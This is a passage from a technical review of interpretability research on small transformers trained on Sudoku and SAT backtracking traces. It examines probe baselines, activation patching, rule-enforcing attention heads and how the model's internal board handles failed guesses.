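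These two figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a probe could find candidates without any substructure directions. A digit is a candidate for a cell if it appears in none of the 20 cells that share a substructure with that cell, so the probe could count the clue tokens that place the digit in one of those 20 cells. If the tokens' directions were all perpendicular to each other, the cosine between two such probes would be the number of cells they both count, divided by 20. Two cells in the same row but different boxes have seven of these cells in common, which gives a cosine of 0.35. Two cells in the same row and box have 13 in common, which gives 0.65.

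| Relation between the two cells | Measured at layer 6 | Predicted from three substructure directions | Predicted from counting 20 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared substructures | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| One shared substructure | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| None shared, but boxes in the same band or stack | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 |
| No relation | −0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

The third row distinguishes the two explanations. A band is three boxes side by side, and a stack is three boxes on top of one another. Two cells in the same band can share six of the counted cells without sharing a substructure, so the counting explanation predicts a cosine of 0.30. The measured value is close to zero, which supports the substructure explanation. After the last layer, the values in the bottom two rows rise to about 0.22 and 0.12, closer to the counting pattern, and the candidate probes become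 much less accurate.

### Ruling out easier explanations for a good probe

A probe can score high because the test data resembles the training data too closely. At the anchor, each puzzle supplies one vector, so Kniazev and Fijalkow's split puts no puzzle in both sets. At later positions, one trace supplies dozens of boards, each differing from the next by a single placement. A random split of these positions would put near-copies of the same board in both sets, so the split has to keep all positions from a puzzle in the same set.

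A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the fact. Late in a trace, almost every digit is present in almost every substructure, so a probe that detects only how full the grid is will usually be right. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check that can expose this, which is to train a second probe on random labels that only the probe itself could have learned, and compare the two scores. For Sudoku, one could shuffle the real labels among boards with the same number of empty cells. This keeps each label as common as before at that stage but removes its connection to the particular board.

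*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a control of this kind to probes that predict success from the internal vectors of two language models. Success rates vary with position, so the control shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position. The probes are compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

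The most important baseline for the Sudoku probes is a sum of the input tokens. Before any placement has been withdrawn, a digit's presence in a row equals the number of tokens that put it there, which is 0 or 1. Presence is therefore linear in the sum of the tokens, so a probe could be very accurate even if the model only added up its clues. Li and colleagues did not probe separately for whether an Othello square was occupied for this reason. Nanda and colleagues could read occupancy with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. Jiang (2026) makes the same point in *Refit the Probe* about nested brackets, where the depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.

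To run this baseline, a researcher trains the same probes on the sum of the model's embeddings for all tokens so far. Kniazev and Fijalkow report neither this test nor one with shuffled labels, so the perfect score alone does not show that the model computes anything about substructures.

Two of their other results suggest that the model does more than compute a plain sum. A plain sum could be ready after one layer, but probes trained after layers 1 to 3 fail on all later layers, while those trained after layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly on each other's layers, so the directions become stable only at layer 4. A plain sum should also preserve the digit in each cell about as well as presence, but in the middle layers probes can read presence perfectly and not the digits.

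Positions after a pop give a stronger test, because the sum of placements still includes the withdrawn ones while the correct board does not. If the probes still recover the correct board at those positions, simple addition cannot explain their accuracy.

### When the ranking is right and the answers are wrong

Following the board through a trace requires using the probes away from the anchor. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied them unchanged at later positions. Throughout the trace, boards on which a digit was present still scored higher than boards on which it was absent, with an AUC that stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 after layer 8. Exact-match accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled, but given the high AUC, this does not show that the model loses track of the board.

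The problem is the threshold. Kniazev and Fijalkow explain that the offset k learned at the anchor is no longer suitable late in a trace because digits are present far more often there. But the scores themselves must also have shifted. If present and absent digits had kept their scores from the anchor, a threshold that separated them perfectly there would still do so, however common each became.

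Suppose that absent digits score −4 at the anchor and present digits +4, with the threshold at 0. Later in the trace, all the scores drop by 6, for example because a component of the stream grows with the number of placements. Absent digits now score −10 and present digits −2. The ranking is still perfect, but the probe classifies every digit as absent. The actual scores shift in a similar way. After the last layer, the mean squared error of the probes approaches 1.0 near the end of the trace, so nearly all their answers are confidently wrong.

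Exact-match scoring exaggerates the fall. If each of the 27 answers for a digit were right 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, all 27 would be right only 44% of the time.

The remedy is to keep the direction w and fit a new offset for each stage of the trace, using separate puzzles with the same number of empty cells. Training a new probe at every stage would also give accurate answers, but it would not show that the model uses the same direction throughout. The AUC alone is not enough because it compares many boards and cannot classify a single one. To tell whether a probe still detects a withdrawn 5 in column 7 after a particular pop, a researcher needs a threshold that is valid at that point.

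### Overwriting the board

Kniazev and Fijalkow next tested whether the model uses what the probes read. They collected 300 boards at the anchor, together with the next step, in which a digit d goes into some cell. Let x₁ be the stream at the anchor and x₂ the stream one step later. They changed x₁ to

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ_S (ŵ_S·x₂ − ŵ_S·x₁) ŵ_S,

where S stands in turn for the cell's row, column and box, and ŵ_S is the probe direction for "d is present in S", scaled to length 1. The difference in brackets is how far the stream moves along that direction between the two boards. The patch makes the same move at the anchor and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. The stream then indicates that d is already in the row, column and box, so the model should no longer place it in the cell.

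Before the patch, that placement was the model's top prediction, with an average logit of 16.8. The table shows the results of patching after different layers.

| Layer | Fall in the logit | Top prediction changed | New top prediction legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| Second | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| Third | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| Fourth | 23.7 | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| Fifth | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
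| Eighth | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

(Kniazev and Fijalkow number the layers from 0 in these results but from 1 in their probe results, so the peak that they place at layer 4 appears to be in the fifth layer.)

A fall of about 25 logits is very large, and they conclude from it that the model uses the directions. The new predictions are also legal, which they take as a sign that the patched state remains coherent.

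The first row is a problem for both conclusions. After the first layer, the model does not yet have the stable directions that the probes find in later layers, but the patch still lowers the logit by 14 and changes almost every prediction. The new prediction is legal about as often as it is at the peak. Most boards allow several legal placements, so the model may just be predicting the placement it had ranked second. Neither a large effect nor a legal replacement is therefore enough to show that later layers read the board from these directions.

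One possible explanation is that the patch acts directly on the output. The model computes a placement's logit as the dot product of the final stream with that token's unembedding vector. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that these vectors are organised by substructure. The vectors of two tokens have a cosine of about 0.2 if the tokens share a row and a digit, and about 0.37 if they also share a box, while those of unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular. So the vectors for tokens that place d in a given row share a component. If the probe direction for "d is present in this row" points against that component, adding it lowers those tokens' logits even if no later layer responds to it, because whatever a patch adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

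The patch may also carry over more than the board. The vector x₂ comes from a later position than x₁, and the probes' scores drift from one position to the next, so part of the transplanted change could be this drift. A cleaner version would add the placement to the puzzle as an extra clue and take both vectors from the anchor.

### Which comparisons would settle it

The simplest control is to move the activations by the same amount along random directions. Jiang found that small models trained on parity and bracket tasks lost at most 0.004 of their accuracy above chance when random directions with about the same variance as the probe's were removed, so the larger losses from removing the probe directions were specific to those directions. For Sudoku, it would also help to patch the wrong digit in the right substructures, and the right digit in substructures that do not contain the cell.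 Neither patch should have much effect on the target placement.

These comparisons can rule out general damage, but not a direct effect on the output. A researcher can measure the direct effect by applying the patch while holding the contributions of all later layers at their unpatched values. Any fall in the logit that remains is direct. Removing all the unembedding vectors from the probe directions would be less practical, because the 729 vectors may well span all 576 dimensions and leave nothing to patch. A researcher could instead remove only the target token's vector.

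A more informative test is whether the patch affects a different digit. For example, if a cell's only candidates are 4 and 9, the stream can be patched to encode a 9 elsewhere in the cell's row, which leaves 4 as the only candidate. If later layers use the board, the logit of 4 should rise. A patch that only pushed directly against placing 9 would not obviously have this effect. The test has to use the logit because the probability of 4 would rise anyway once 9 became less likely.

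The result should also be compared with a patch of the entire stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call this whole-state patching and recommend it as a reference because it involves no choice of direction. They show that the effect of patching along one direction ŵ is approximately

(g·ŵ)(ŵ·Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two streams and g is the gradient, which gives the response of the output to small changes in the stream. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can exceed the whole if the others push the output back. With Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), patching everything changes the output by 1, but patching along the direction halfway between the two vectors changes it by 1.21. An unusually large effect is therefore no proof that a direction isolates the concept well.

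In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the excess came mostly from methods that search for directions with a large effect on the output. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes only to predict presence, which makes an inflated effect less likely. But they do not give the figure for the whole stream, so it is unclear whether 25 logits exceeds it.

Patching along a single direction can even change the output through a pathway that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, x, 0 and x, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. If one patches along an equal mixture of the first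 two, the difference in the first value also changes the second, and the output switches to the new input as if one had patched the third.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in the language model GPT-2 Small. A direction in one MLP layer appeared to carry information about the order of two names, and patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP layer had no such effect. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test shrank the reduction much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%. Kniazev and Fijalkow's directions are also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

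None of this would show that the model needs these particular directions, because the stream may contain the same fact more than once. Jiang tested this by removing a probe's direction and training a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in every case Jiang checked. On parity and a related task, removing one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing directions one after another until probes failed, or until 100 were gone, reduced accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by under 4%. For Sudoku, a comparison with random sets would be essential because the 243 presence directions could take up as much as 42% of the stream, and deleting that much at random might stop the model from working.

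### The heads that enforce the rules

Kniazev and Fijalkow's other causal tests switch off parts of the model, so they do not depend on the probe directions. The researchers first looked at which positions the middle-layer attention heads attend to at the anchor, and found that many concentrate on the clues in one box, band or stack. Such a head lowers the logits for placing a digit in a row, column or box it covers if the digit is already there, and raises them if it is absent.

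To test this, they replaced the output of three heads, one at a time, with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured the logits of illegal placements, which would repeat a digit, in the region the head covers and in a comparable region elsewhere.

| Head | Region it covers | Change in that region | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
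| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Each head suppresses illegal placements, but only in its own region. The effects are small compared with the 25 logits from patching. Several heads often cover the same region, so removing one may leave most of the suppression in place. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report whether the model made more illegal placements, and they tested only these three heads.

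The heads also affect how to interpret the patch's direct effect, because they write vectors that lower the logits of illegal placements without help from later layers. If the presence probes also detect these vectors, then part of the model's record that a digit is present also lowers the logit for placing it again. A large direct effect would then be part of how the model uses the board. Only the part of the effect that depends on later layers would show that those layers compute something further from the board.

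### The neurons that recognise a naked single

The clearest case of such further computation is in the last MLP. Kniazev and Fijalkow collected about 1.07 million naked singles from 488,000 boards and applied the logit lens just before the last MLP. In 98.8% of cases, the correct digit already had the highest logit of the nine possible placements in its cell. In these cases, the model had computed the right digit for the cell but still had to select that cell over all the others.

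They then looked for neurons that respond when a particular cell has exactly one candidate. For each neuron and cell, they calculated the neuron's average activation for every possible number of candidates, then took the average for one candidate and subtracted the highest of the others. Almost all the differences were near zero, but 91 neurons had differences above 3. These neurons cover the whole grid, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

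When one of these neurons is active, it raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and hardly affects any other cell. The neuron does not need to encode which digit is correct, because that digit already has the highest logit in the cell. Raising all nine logits together therefore makes that placement the model's top prediction.

To test the neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 boards with two naked singles and switched off the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, by again replacing their activations with an average. The logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. On each board, both logits come from the same run, so general damage to the model cannot explain the difference.

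The fall is 11.4 logits, but Kniazev and Fijalkow calculate from the weights that an active neuron adds only about 3.0. That figure is probably the effect per unit of activation. An activation of nearly 4, which is plausible for neurons selected for a difference above 3, would then account for the fall.

This is stronger evidence than the patching result because it identifies the components, predicts which placement will be impaired, and includes a control on the same board. But it covers only the easiest kind of move. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not identify a circuit for hidden singles, and the solver that generated their training data guesses only when no cell has just one candidate left. All 91 neurons should be inactive then, so something else in the model has to raise the logit of the push token.

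## Following the internal board through a failed guess

The patching and head experiments all use the anchor, so they do not test what happens to the board after a failed guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their probes throughout the traces of 1,280 puzzles, but they averaged the results by the number of empty cells and did not examine retreats separately. Positions just after a pop make up a small share of most traces, so the probes could fail there without lowering the average much.

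### Why the second push is a good place to probe

After a pop, adding up the tokens so far no longer gives the correct board. Suppose the solver guesses a 5, deduces 12 more placements and reaches a contradiction. The sum of the tokens still includes all 13 placements, while the correct board includes none of them. The disagreement is greatest right after the pop and shrinks as the solver, in the next branch, puts many of the same digits back into the same rows, columns and boxes. On a finished grid, every row, column and box contains every digit, so the sum and the board agree again.

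The pop is the first token that signals the end of the branch, but the push after it is easier to interpret because it can be compared with the push before the failed guess. The token and the correct board are the same at both pushes, so if a probe gives different readings, the cause must be the failed attempt in between or the later position in the trace. Such differences would not be surprising, since Phua and colleagues found that models trained on whole traces often produce different decisions when two histories lead to the same state.

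The model may not need the restored board at the second push. The solver that generated its training traces always goes on to another candidate for the same cell, so the model only has to represent which cell that is and which digits remain. It needs the rest of the board one token later, when it starts deducing again. Training therefore does little to make the model clear away the failed branch by the second push.

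### Three hypotheses in the four-clause puzzle

In the four-clause puzzle, the solver guesses a=1, deduces b=1, finds a contradiction and tries a=0:

`[push][a=1][b=1][pop][push][a=0][c=1][b=1][success]`

There are three main hypotheses about the model's record at the second push:

- **Erasure:** neither a=1 nor b=1 counts as in force any more.
- **Late erasure:** both still count at the second push and stop counting later.
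- **Separate memory:** both are gone from the board, but the model keeps a record that a=1 failed. The record may have a direction of its own, or it may share the direction that normally means "a=1 is in force".

| Hypothesis | "a=1 in force" at the second push | "b=1 in force" at the second push | "b=1 in force" just after a=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | no | no | no |
| Late erasure | yes | yes | no, or yes until the trace gives b a new value |
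| Separate memory, own direction | no | no | no |
| Separate memory, shared direction | yes | no | no |

The reading for b=1 is the most useful because b=1 was a deduction, so the model does not need to store it as a failed guess. We cannot tell from the reading for a=1 whether the model was late to erase a=1 or was storing a memory of the failed guess along the same direction.

Board probes also cannot show whether the model has simply erased the failed guess or still stores a memory of it in a separate direction. Testing this requires a new probe for "a=1 has failed". Even if the result is negative, later layers could still retrieve the failed guess from the context when the model needs it.

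The last column applies to the position of a=0 but not to the next one. Once c=1 is in place, the fourth clause forces b=1, so a probe at that next position might respond to the value the model is about to write.

The next token gives the model more information but no more layers, so late erasure does not simply mean that the model needs more time. A model that kept the last value written for each variable would treat a=1 as current until the trace wrote a=0, and b=1 as current until the trace wrote another value for b. This form of late erasure is overwriting, the rule that Giannoulis and colleagues use to extract the answer from a finished trace.

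### The one published observation

The only published observation of the Sudoku model's board after a failed guess covers a single puzzle. The deduction rules yielded nothing further, and the cell in row 6, column 7 could take either 1 or 5. At the first push, a probe indicated that column 7 could still take a 5. The model guessed 5, reached a contradiction several placements later, and wrote a pop and another push. At this second push, the probe indicated that 5 was no longer possible in column 7. As soon as the model had placed the 1, the probe indicated that 5 was possible in column 7 again.

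A preliminary interpretation is that the model actively suppresses the failed digit. In the table's terms, this would be a separate memory that shares a direction with the board. This could work because marking 5 as present in column 7 is enough to rule it out for the cell.

However, the mark does not describe the board correctly. After the pop, column 7 has no 5 and still needs one, which must go in another cell because 5 failed in row 6. The false mark does no harm for one token, because the next token fills the cell in row 6 anyway. If the mark lasted, it would rule out every remaining place for the 5 in that column. It disappears after the 1, which fits the idea of a temporary memory.

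Late erasure predicts the same three readings: column 7 has no 5 before the guess, the withdrawn 5 still counts at the second push, and it stops counting once the 1 is in place. Overwriting explains the timing, since the 1 goes into the cell that held the 5. The leftover 5 would also make the model less likely to guess 5 again, so a model that clears its board late could avoid repeating a failed guess without any dedicated memory.

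The reading could also be a probe error. The published account gives no threshold fitted to positions after a retreat, and it singles out one of 81 column-digit pairs. If the probes were wrong on 5% of these pairs, a typical board would show about four errors. One known source of error is unlikely to explain the reading, though, because Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes after the last layer drift towards classifying digits as absent late in a trace, whereas here the probe classified an absent digit as present.

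### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

The other digits placed in the abandoned branch can help distinguish late erasure from separate memory. Suppose the model deduced from the failed 5 that an 8 goes in column 3, which had no 8 before. At the second push, late erasure predicts that the probe for 8 in column 3 will still indicate "present", while separate memory predicts "absent" because the 8 was not a guess. If the 8 is still there, the researcher can read the probe again after the new guess to test for overwriting, which would keep the 8 until the trace writes a new digit in its cell. The test should leave out digits that the new branch is about to put back in the same column.

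**Probing the row and box of the guess can help distinguish late erasure from a memory.** The failed 5 was in row 6 and box 6 as well as column 7. Late erasure predicts that the probes will indicate a 5 in all three. A memory needs to mark only one of them to rule out the cell, so a mark in the column alone would be evidence against late erasure. Marks in all three would be compatible with both explanations.

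**Cells with three candidates can show whether the model keeps all its rejected guesses or only the latest one.** Suppose a cell can take 1, 5 or 8, and first 5 and then 1 fail. At the third push, a memory of all rejected guesses must include both 5 and 1, while a memory that is overwritten each time contains only 1. Cells with two candidates can't show this, because the model can always take the digit it did not take last time. The solver prefers cells with few candidates, so the training traces may rarely have required more than this shortcut.

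Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, found a similar shortcut in Mamba-2, a state space model that carries a fixed-size summary forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. The model read a series of bits, mixed with commands to undo the latest one, and had to report the current bit. A two-layer version got 98.55% of ordinary test sequences right. When Zhou gave it 11 bits followed by ten undo commands, its accuracy fell to 41.10%, worse than chance. Zhou concludes that the model often flipped the current bit instead of retrieving an earlier one. Flipping gives the correct answer after a single undo whenever the last two bits differ, so tests with isolated undo commands would have missed much of the problem.

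Nested guesses are worth comparing. If an inner guess fails while an outer one is open, the model should still count the outer guess and its deductions at the next push. A model that erases late would also keep the inner branch, while one that cleared everything since the first push would lose the outer guess. If every candidate for the inner cell fails, the solver withdraws the outer guess too and tries a new value in the outer cell. The inner rejections then no longer apply, because they depended on the outer guess. A model that remembered only a list of failed placements would wrongly keep them.

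**Patching the directions for the failed digit.** The patching formula used at the anchor works here too, with the second push as the position to change and the first push as the source. The patch resets "5 is present" in row 6, column 7 and box 6 to its earlier values. If the logit for guessing 5 rises towards the logit for guessing 1, or above it, the model was using these directions to avoid the failed digit. This result alone would not show a separate memory, because removing a 5 that the model had failed to erase would have the same effect, so the researcher also needs the readings for the rest of the branch.

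If the patch has no effect, the model may still have a memory, because the failed guess remains in the context and later layers can read it again. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found such recovery in a task where objects swap places. Transplanting the internal state from another history moved the model's answers towards that state in 28% to 59% of questions about the changed objects, compared with 13% to 39% for a sham edit. When the model could reason in writing before answering, it went through the history again and undid the transplant. In Sudoku, measuring the logits for the next token leaves less opportunity for such recovery.

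The same study also discarded an early version of its edit, even though it had moved all 144 changed objects. When asked for the last swap, the model named the transplanted one every time, so the edit had replaced the record of the event as well as the state. To avoid the equivalent mistake in Sudoku, the patch should apply at the second push and leave the position of the failed guess unpatched.

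### Sample, thresholds and controls

One example cannot show how often the pattern occurs. A researcher could estimate its frequency to within about three percentage points by examining one failed guess from each of 1,000 new puzzles. Taking only one per puzzle keeps the cases independent. Replaying each trace in an exact solver would let the researcher exclude retreats that followed a false deduction. Nested failures and cells with three candidates need separate samples because a random sample may contain few of them.

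A good way to set the thresholds is to refit the anchor probes' offsets at first pushes in a separate set of puzzles. Each second push in the test set has the same correct board as a first push, so how full the grid is does not distort the comparison. Readings after the new guess need different offsets because they come from placement tokens. The researcher should choose the layer and the thresholds before looking at the second pushes.

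The two pushes still differ in position. To control for this, the researcher can probe pushes that occur equally late in traces where no guess has failed. Another control uses digits that the failed branch did not place. If the probes start to indicate that these digits are present too, the change is not specific to the branch. The token-sum baseline shows what the probes would read if nothing were erased.

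A model that cannot attend to the failed branch would provide the opposite baseline. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) describes a suitable attention mask for a system that searches for information and can discard steps. The mask adds −∞ to the attention score of every token removed by an earlier pop, which makes its weight zero. A Sudoku model trained with this mask could still get information about the branch through the pop token if that token can attend to the branch. Otherwise, the model would have no record that 5 had failed and might guess it again. Masking only the deductions, and not the failed guess, would avoid this.

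### How attention could match a retreat to its guess

To erase the right placements, the model has to locate the start of the failed branch. Early layers could compute the depth at each position, which is the number of pushes so far minus the number of pops. The pop in the four-clause trace lowers the depth from 1 to 0, so it matches the latest push that raised the depth from 0 to 1. A head in a later layer could find that push, and everything between the push and the pop would belong to the failed branch.

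Small transformers can learn this kind of matching for brackets. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. At each closing bracket, the second layer gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking attention to that bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by about 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

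Probes could also read the depth from these models. Removing the probe's directions from the residual stream hardly changed the accuracy, but removing the corresponding components from the vectors that determine where the model attends cut attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the model uses those components to find the match, although Sharma and colleagues give no comparison with random directions for this test. In the Sudoku model, patching the board directions could similarly miss a mechanism that blocking attention to the failed guess would reveal.

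A model can also handle nested brackets without such a clear match. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that two-layer models with at least 97% accuracy usually did not attend only to the last unmatched bracket. They also proved that, if the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, perfect prediction requires matched brackets to cancel each other's influence. Even a head that attends equally to all positions can meet this condition.

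A failed branch should likewise have no net effect on the internal board once the model backtracks. But the failed guess must still influence the next one, because otherwise the model would repeat its mistakes.

### Depth-first search in two layers

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses cancellation to build a two-layer transformer that searches a directed graph. The transformer's trace lists the nodes it visits, repeating the earlier node whenever it goes back. The first layer copies the previous node into each position, so every position contains a step from one node to the next. The second layer has two heads, one for moving forward and one for going back.

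Suppose node r leads to u, and u leads to x and y. The search has gone from r to u, tried x and returned, so the trace is r, u, x, u. The backtracking head collects the steps into and out of u:

| Step | Contribution |
|---|---|
| r → u | +r |
| u → x | −x |
| x → u | +x |

The step to x and back cancels out, which leaves r, the node to return to if nothing else remains. The forward head adds a score for each node that u leads to and subtracts a score for each node already in the trace. This gives x a score of 0 and y a positive score. The forward scores carry more weight than the backtracking score, so the model moves to y. After y fails too, only r has a positive score, so the model returns to r.

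A Sudoku trace provides less help because a pop does not identify the board to which the solver returns, and no single token represents a board. Permanently excluding every placement already tried would also be wrong, since a placement can appear in a failed branch and again in the solution, as b=1 does in the four-clause puzzle. The Sudoku model could use cancellation by gathering the failed branch's placements at the pop position and subtracting them at later positions.

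*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to divide the search of a hidden tree between two heads. One head attends to earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of actions already tried there. The other detects that the current leaf is not the goal and triggers the retreat. The first head is an example of a separate memory, since it looks up the rejected actions in the context when they are needed. In Sudoku, a head could do something similar at the second push by finding the earlier position with the same board. The model would have to restore the board before this head acts, which is incompatible with late erasure.

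The transformer in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) also needs only two layers and two heads. The first layer determines whether the current node has an unvisited neighbour. In the second layer, one head finds that neighbour and the other retrieves the parent. Each output vector encodes the current state of the search and becomes part of the input for the next step, whereas the Sudoku model receives only the chosen token back.

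### What the constructions imply for a trained Sudoku model

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. Two layers suffice for these search tasks, so an eight-layer model is probably deep enough to match retreats with guesses. But many other sets of weights may produce the same traces, and a construction does not indicate which set training will find.

Theorems about training do cover what a model learns, but under strong assumptions. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the weights that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. They train on relabelled copies of one small graph. They prove that the model then learns to search graphs it has never seen, and in an experiment with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test states. But the result depends on the initial weights. If all the trainable weights start equal, the backtracking head may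 never become active.

Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can produce their two heads if training starts with trees of depth 1 and continues with depth 2. The resulting model also succeeds on deeper trees. In their task, the environment labels each failed leaf, whereas a Sudoku model has to recognise a contradiction by itself. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained all their model's weights together on next-token prediction, so neither theorem applies to it.

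The constructions still help researchers decide what to measure. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so researchers can calculate how much each token contributes to "5 is present in column 7" at the second push. If the model ignores the failed branch, the withdrawn 5 will contribute close to zero. If it uses cancellation, the 5 will make a positive contribution and the pop a matching negative one. Under late erasure, the positive contribution will remain with nothing to offset it.

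Kniazev and Fijalkow do not explain how the attention heads choose which positions to attend to, so all three patterns are possible. The pattern may also vary between training runs. One of Sharma and colleagues' bracket models matched brackets in its first layer instead of its second and was about as accurate as the others. The measurements should therefore cover several Sudoku models trained from different random starting weights.

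## Does the decision to retreat depend on the position or on the path to it?

Information about a failed branch that remains in a model's internal vectors matters most if it changes what the model does next. Researchers can test whether it does, without knowing where the model stores it, by comparing two runs that reach the same search state by different routes. The right next step is the same for both runs, so if the model's output differs, it depends on the route.

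The four-clause puzzle provides an example. After the guess a=1, the first clause forces b=1 and the second forces b=0. A solver that picks forced values at random can therefore write either of two failed branches:

`[push][a=1][b=1][pop][push]`

`[push][a=1][b=0][pop][push]`

At the last push, both boards are empty and a=1 is the only rejected value, so a=0 is the only guess left in both cases. A model that has erased the failed branch should respond identically to both. If it erases the branch late, it would still have b=1 in one case and b=0 in the other, whereas a memory of the failed guess would be the same in both. Pairs like this can therefore also help separate the hypotheses about the second push.

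### Fixing the definition of the state

For a search state S, Phua and colleagues define the correct decision about retreating as

Y*(S) = 1 if propagation exposes a contradiction in S, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 means retreat and 0 means continue. The path does not appear in this definition.

A test of path dependence can go wrong if its definition of the state is incomplete. In the four-clause trace, a model should guess a=1 at the first push and a=0 at the second. A researcher who compared only the boards would treat the two pushes as equal and wrongly call the model path-dependent for making different guesses.

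The definition of a position must include more for some decisions than for others. If the model guesses a=0 and then falsely deduces c=0, it should pop whether or not it has already tried a=1, but what it should do after the pop depends on whether it has. It also matters which placements were guesses. The model can reach the solution a=0, b=1, c=1 by guessing a=0 or by guessing b=1, and a pop would withdraw a different guess in each case. For this reason, Phua and colleagues also matched their pairs on the number of open guesses.

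### What the model does and what outside code does

In their experiments, the transformer chooses the next variable and value, and decides whether to retreat. An ordinary program does the rest. It runs unit propagation, exposes contradictions, keeps the list of tried alternatives, writes the state into the trace, and works out how far back to go. The transformer therefore has much less to do than Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku model, which has to make every deduction itself. Without the program's help, all of the models solved almost nothing.

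The transformers have six layers and about 6 million parameters, and each learned from 5,000 solver traces. The main task is 3-SAT, in which every clause has three conditions, with 50 variables and about 200 clauses. The other tasks are graph colouring (connected nodes need different colours), Blocks World (the model rearranges stacks of blocks), and parsing with an ambiguous grammar.

### Facts scattered through the trace

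A model may depend on the path because it cannot collect all the facts that make up the state. Phua and colleagues call this scattered retrieval and demonstrate it on a simpler task, writing out a depth-first walk through a tree. The tree's root has k children, and each time the model returns to the root, it must decide whether it has visited them all. The trace records the visits one by one, so the model has to retrieve k facts from k places.

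If the model retrieves each fact correctly with probability r, and the errors are independent, it retrieves all k facts correctly with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.99, that is about 96% for four children and 53% for 64. The measured accuracies followed a curve of this shape, with some deviation at 128 children.

Phua and colleagues fix this by restating facts where the model must use them, which they call localization. Here, the trace lists the visited children at every return. With 64 children, a model trained on such traces reached 99% accuracy in fewer than ten passes through the training data, although the traces grew from 455 tokens to 7,402. However, the model trained on plain traces also reached 99% after about 20 passes and ended at 99.9% or better. The rᵏ curve therefore probably describes a model that has not finished training, at least up to 64 children. With 128 children, extra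 memory tokens left the model at 1.6% accuracy, although they had given perfect accuracy with 64, and a larger network hardly helped.

Sudoku traces with push and pop tokens spread the board state across the trace by design. If a model responds differently to two paths that lead to the same position, it may have missed a fact about that position on one of them.

### When the path influences the decision

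The path can influence the decision even when the current step states everything the model needs. Phua and colleagues call this history entanglement. Next-token training allows it because a solver's next action correlates with its path as well as its state, and any cue that improves the prediction lowers the loss. The path adds little to the prediction, though. A linear classifier predicted the decision with 81.6% accuracy from the state alone and 83.0% with the history added.

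Phua and colleagues give a formula for the size of the effect. Let f(T, H) be the model's probability of retreating when the trace describes the current state as T and the earlier steps are H. The entanglement is the variance of f across histories that lead to the same T, averaged over all T. It can be calculated from pairs:

E[Var(f | T)] = ½ E[(f(T, H) − f(T, H′))²],

where H′ is a second history drawn independently for the same T. Suppose that half of the histories give a retreat probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The variance is 0.16. Two random histories disagree half the time, with a squared difference of 0.64, so half the average squared difference is also 0.16.

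Their fix is an attention mask called Selective State Attention (SSA). Each step can attend to the puzzle and to itself but not to earlier steps, and position numbers restart at each step. The output therefore cannot depend on earlier steps, whatever the model's weights are. The mask adds no parameters and leaves the training data and loss unchanged.

### Results on pairs with the same state

Phua and colleagues collected 28,420 pairs of moments in SAT searches that had the same state but different histories. The model with ordinary attention chose the same action at both moments in 71.4% of these pairs, and in 89.1% of 458 graph-colouring pairs. The masked model did so in every pair on both tasks, but the mask guarantees this, so the result only confirms that the code works.

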